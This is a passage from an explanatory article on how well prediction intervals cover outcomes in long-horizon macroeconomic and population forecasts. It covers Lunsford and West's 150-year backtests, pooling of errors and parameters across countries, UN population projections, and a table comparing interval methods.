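Each series had only 116 to 178 separate test periods, so small differences between the first two methods mean little, but the simulated paths did much worse on all three. The adjusted method also had an advantage because the researchers supplied the persistence of each series. Müller and Watson had reported 85% coverage for their own intervals on nearly the same interest rate data, so details of the implementation may matter too.

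Methods with similar results on daily data can give very different forecasts for the economy. For average US growth per head over 25 years, Chudý and colleagues give a 67% interval of −1.1% to 4.8%, more than four times as wide as Müller and Watson's. Chudý and colleagues assumed that shocks to growth fade slowly, whereas Müller and Watson allowed them to fade faster if the data supported it. An investor or pension fund would plan very differently for the two ranges, and six-month tests cannot show which is right.

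### 136 series over 150 years

The best direct evidence on forecasts decades ahead comes from Lunsford and West (2024), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*. They collected data on ten economic variables, each for 7 to 18 countries, for a total of 136 series of about 150 years each. They fitted every model to the first 48 years, forecast the average over the next 10, 25 and 50 years, then moved forward one year and did the same again. They ran this procedure twice, fitting the models to the most recent 48 years in one run and to all earlier data in the other.

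Three of the six models are simple: a constant mean with independent noise, a first-order autoregression and a random walk. The other three are versions of Müller and Watson's method without the final widening. One sets d to 0, one sets it to 1 and one treats it as unknown.

Lunsford and West used 68% intervals because outcomes in the tails are too rare to count reliably. Even so, each series had at most ten non-overlapping forecasts at the 10-year horizon, four at 25 years and two at 50. The table gives the median percentage coverage across series, with the range of the middle half in brackets, against a target of 68.

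| Model | Stationary, 10 years | 25 years | 50 years | Persistent, 10 years | 25 years | 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant mean | 50 (39–66) | 42 (27–63) | 27 (13–59) | 13 (10–20) | 9 (6–12) | 4 (0–12) |
| Slow cycles, d = 0 | 64 (55–73) | 58 (44–69) | 49 (22–70) | 35 (26–43) | 22 (15–30) | 12 (0–20) |
| Autoregression | 70 (61–80) | 66 (53–78) | 54 (28–80) | 55 (45–65) | 40 (27–58) | 31 (24–50) |
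| Slow cycles, d unknown | 73 (66–80) | 67 (55–77) | 58 (32–81) | 56 (45–66) | 39 (27–56) | 33 (26–52) |
| Random walk | 95 (90–97) | 98 (95–99) | 100 (98–100) | 70 (58–77) | 72 (39–84) | 78 (44–89) |
| Slow cycles, d = 1 | 77 (72–83) | 86 (81–91) | 92 (89–95) | 63 (51–71) | 61 (31–77) | 64 (36–83) |

Lunsford and West judge the autoregression and the version with unknown d reasonably calibrated at 10 and 25 years for the 92 "stationary" series, such as inflation, stock returns, and growth in GDP, productivity and population. They choose the random walk for the 44 "persistent" series, which include interest rates and exchange rates adjusted for inflation, relying at 25 years partly on its PIT values. They find no well-calibrated model at 50 years.

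Some of the spread in coverage between series is unavoidable. If each series had ten independent forecasts at 10 years, a perfect model's measured coverage would have a standard error of 15 percentage points, and the middle half of the rates would run from roughly 58% to 78%. With four forecasts at 25 years, the standard error would be 23 points and the range roughly 52% to 84%. The autoregression's results for stationary series are about that good. But the series share wars and depressions, so their median coverage is also less certain than it would be with 92 independent series.

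The variance formulas in Lunsford and West's *Online-Only Appendix for An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts* (2024) explain why a mistake about persistence costs more at longer horizons. For a constant mean estimated from n years, and for a random walk, the average over the next h years has error variance

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac1h+\frac1n\right)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sigma^2\,\frac{(h+1)(2h+1)}{6h}.$$

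σ is the standard deviation of the yearly values in the first formula and of the yearly changes in the second. With n = 48, lengthening the horizon from 10 to 50 years cuts the first model's standard deviation from 0.35σ to 0.20σ and raises the second's from 2.0σ to 4.1σ. The constant-mean model already includes parameter uncertainty, so it fails because of its form. Its median coverage at ten years was 65% for GDP growth, where the form fits fairly well, and 28% for population growth, where it does not.

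Better coverage required wider intervals. At 25 years, the typical autoregression interval for a stationary series was 1.5 times as wide as the constant-mean one, and the interval with unknown d was 1.7 times as wide. Both methods' interval scores, where lower is better, were within about 2% of the constant-mean model's, so their better coverage roughly offset the extra width. The random walk's intervals were 14 times as wide as the constant-mean ones, and its score was five times as high. For persistent series at 10 years, the random walk's intervals were 2.9 times as wide as the constant-mean ones, but its score was about half as high.

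These results are somewhat better than a forecaster could expect in practice, because a forecaster has to decide in advance which group a series belongs to. Lunsford and West grouped the variables using estimates from the whole test period, which a forecaster in 1918 would not have had. Treating d as unknown did not remove the problem, since coverage for persistent series still fell to 39% at 25 years. The study also used today's revised figures, so it leaves out errors in the data available to forecasters at the time.

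### Borrowing errors from other series

A forecaster with data on 20 countries can pool the forecast errors after putting them on a common scale, for example by dividing each error by the typical size of that country's past changes. Even a single past forecast date then gives 20 ten-year errors, which is enough for a finite 95% conformal interval.

This works if the countries are exchangeable and their errors are not closely related. If errors in the same decade have a correlation of ρ between countries, the errors from m countries measure the variance about as well as

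$$\frac{m}{1+(m-1)\rho^2}$$

independent ones. With ρ = 0.5, 20 countries are worth about 3.5, and a thousand would be worth only 4. If a worldwide recession made every forecast from one date too high, 20 countries would supply 20 records of the same event. And if no such event happened in the three decades on record, adding countries cannot reveal how often one occurs.

The same problem affects products sold by one firm. A retailer can learn from 500 products how far a typical product's sales differ from the forecast, but a new competitor may reduce sales of all 500.

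Pooling is still useful for checking coverage because it can reveal a failure that no single series would show. *Empirical evaluation of prediction intervals for cancer incidence* uses data up to 1987 to make 200 forecasts for combinations of cancer type, sex and Nordic country, and compares them with the case numbers for 1993 to 1997. The nominal 95% intervals covered 52% of outcomes. Coverage was 88% in Iceland, the smallest country, and 25% in Sweden, the largest. It was 84% in the quarter of forecasts with the fewest cases and 26% in the quarter with the most.

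Random variation in the counts probably explains this pattern. If cases occur independently, the 95% range is about ±23% for a yearly count of 70 and about ±8% for a count of 555. A trend forecast that is 15% too low can therefore go unnoticed in the small count but not in the large one. Larger counts have less relative noise, but their trends are no easier to predict, so intervals based mostly on noise are least reliable for large counts.

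### Pooling the parameters

Instead of pooling errors, a hierarchical Bayesian model pools what the series reveal about their parameters. It assumes that each country has its own drift, drawn from a distribution that all the countries share. If the drifts have mean μ and variance τ², and a country's own estimate has variance v, the model's estimate for that country is

$$w\,\hat\mu_i+(1-w)\,\mu,\qquad w=\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+v}.$$

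The less precisely a country's own data determine its drift, the closer its estimate moves to the group mean. In the earlier random walk with 25 yearly changes, v is 0.04 and the error variance 20 years ahead is 36. If drifts differ between countries with a standard deviation of 0.1 and the group mean is known, w is 0.2 and the variance of the drift falls to 0.008. The forecast variance becomes 20 + 400 × 0.008 = 23.2, which makes the interval about 20% narrower.

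The gain from pooling depends on the country belonging to the group. If its true drift is 0.3 above the group mean, an unusual case under this model, the forecast for 20 years ahead is 4.8 too low on average, and the 95% interval contains the outcome about 85% of the time. Pooling parameters also doesn't change the future shocks, including any that the countries share.

The United Nations uses hierarchical models to forecast population. A country where fertility is still high has no data on its own later decline, so the model estimates that decline using data from countries that have already been through one. *Bayesian demography 250 years after Bayes* describes how these models combine curves for the usual course of fertility and mortality with uncertainty about both the parameters and future rates. The early versions treated future migration as known, which left out one source of input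 error.

The UN simulates several thousand paths for each component of population change in its 2024 revision. The United Nations' *WPP2024 Methodology* (2024) describes projections to 2100 as highly uncertain, especially for single countries, and strongly recommends looking at the intervals as well as the central forecast. *Population Projections by Country to 2100* gives 95% intervals for world population of 9.42 to 9.90 billion in 2050 and 9.05 to 11.44 billion in 2100.

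The range for 2050 is only about 2.5% either side of its midpoint. World population can be that predictable because many of the people alive in 2050 have already been born and because errors in different countries partly cancel. The more positively correlated the errors are, the less they cancel. Suppose 20 equally large countries have forecast errors with a correlation of 0.5. If a forecaster treats the errors as independent, a nominal 95% interval for the total covers about 45% of outcomes, even if each country's own interval is right. The UN's low-fertility scenario, in which births are lower everywhere at once, gives 6.99 billion people in 2100, far below the 95% interval for that year.

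Past point forecasts of population have also been less accurate for individual countries and regions than for the world. Our World in Data reports that in 1968 the UN projected a world population of 4.46 billion for 1980, close to the actual 4.44 billion, but that its projection for 2000 was considerably too high.

*Bayesian demography 250 years after Bayes* reports that the intervals from the UN's models were well calibrated in validation tests. Those were backtests, because the method dates from the early 2010s and nobody can yet check a real 25-year forecast. *Probabilistic projection of subnational total fertility rates* reports similar backtests of a related model for regions within 47 countries, with forecasts from 1990 or 1995 to 2010. The researchers also tested the average across each country's regions, which would expose a wrong assumption about correlation between regions. But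 all the regions were tested over the same 15 or 20 years, so including more of them doesn't test the model on other periods.

### The methods side by side

The table assumes 60 yearly observations and, for the methods that use past errors, a 30-year fitting window. The noise-only column uses constant noise and the random walk whose drift is estimated from 25 changes. The column's coverage figures are for nominal 95% intervals unless a cell gives another level.

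| | Noise-only | Past errors | Quantile regression | Conformal | Long-run model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors included | Random noise | Every kind that affected past forecasts | The same, if fitted to out-of-sample errors | The same as past errors | Future shocks, estimated mean and variance, and persistence if left uncertain |
| Data needed | Enough to estimate s | Many separate periods of length h | More than past errors, above all for the tails | At least 9 scores for 90%, 19 for 95% | One long series; 48 years or more in the 150-year test |
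| Guarantee | Right only if the model, parameters and inputs are | Right in the long run for a stationary series and a fixed window | None for new data | Exact if scores are exchangeable; adaptive versions promise only a long-run average | Approximate, for the kinds of persistence allowed |
| Failure at 1 year | Slight if s is right (94%) | Too narrow just after a shock | Tails rest on a few of 30 errors | Uneven between calm and volatile times | Ignores useful short-run movements |
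| At 5 years | Omits accumulated shocks (58%) | 26 errors are worth about 8 | One episode can set a limit | Overlap lowers coverage; updates come 5 years late | Still ignores short-run movements |
| At 10 years | Covers 40% | Gaussian version covers about 87% | Covers between 50% and 91% | Covers between 75% and 95%; updates come 10 years late | Wrong persistence: 55% coverage at a nominal 68% |
| At 25 years | Covers 22%; drift error equals the shocks | 6 errors are worth about 1 | Must extrapolate from shorter horizons | Infinite at 90% and 95% | Wrong persistence: 40% at a nominal 68%; volatility may also change |
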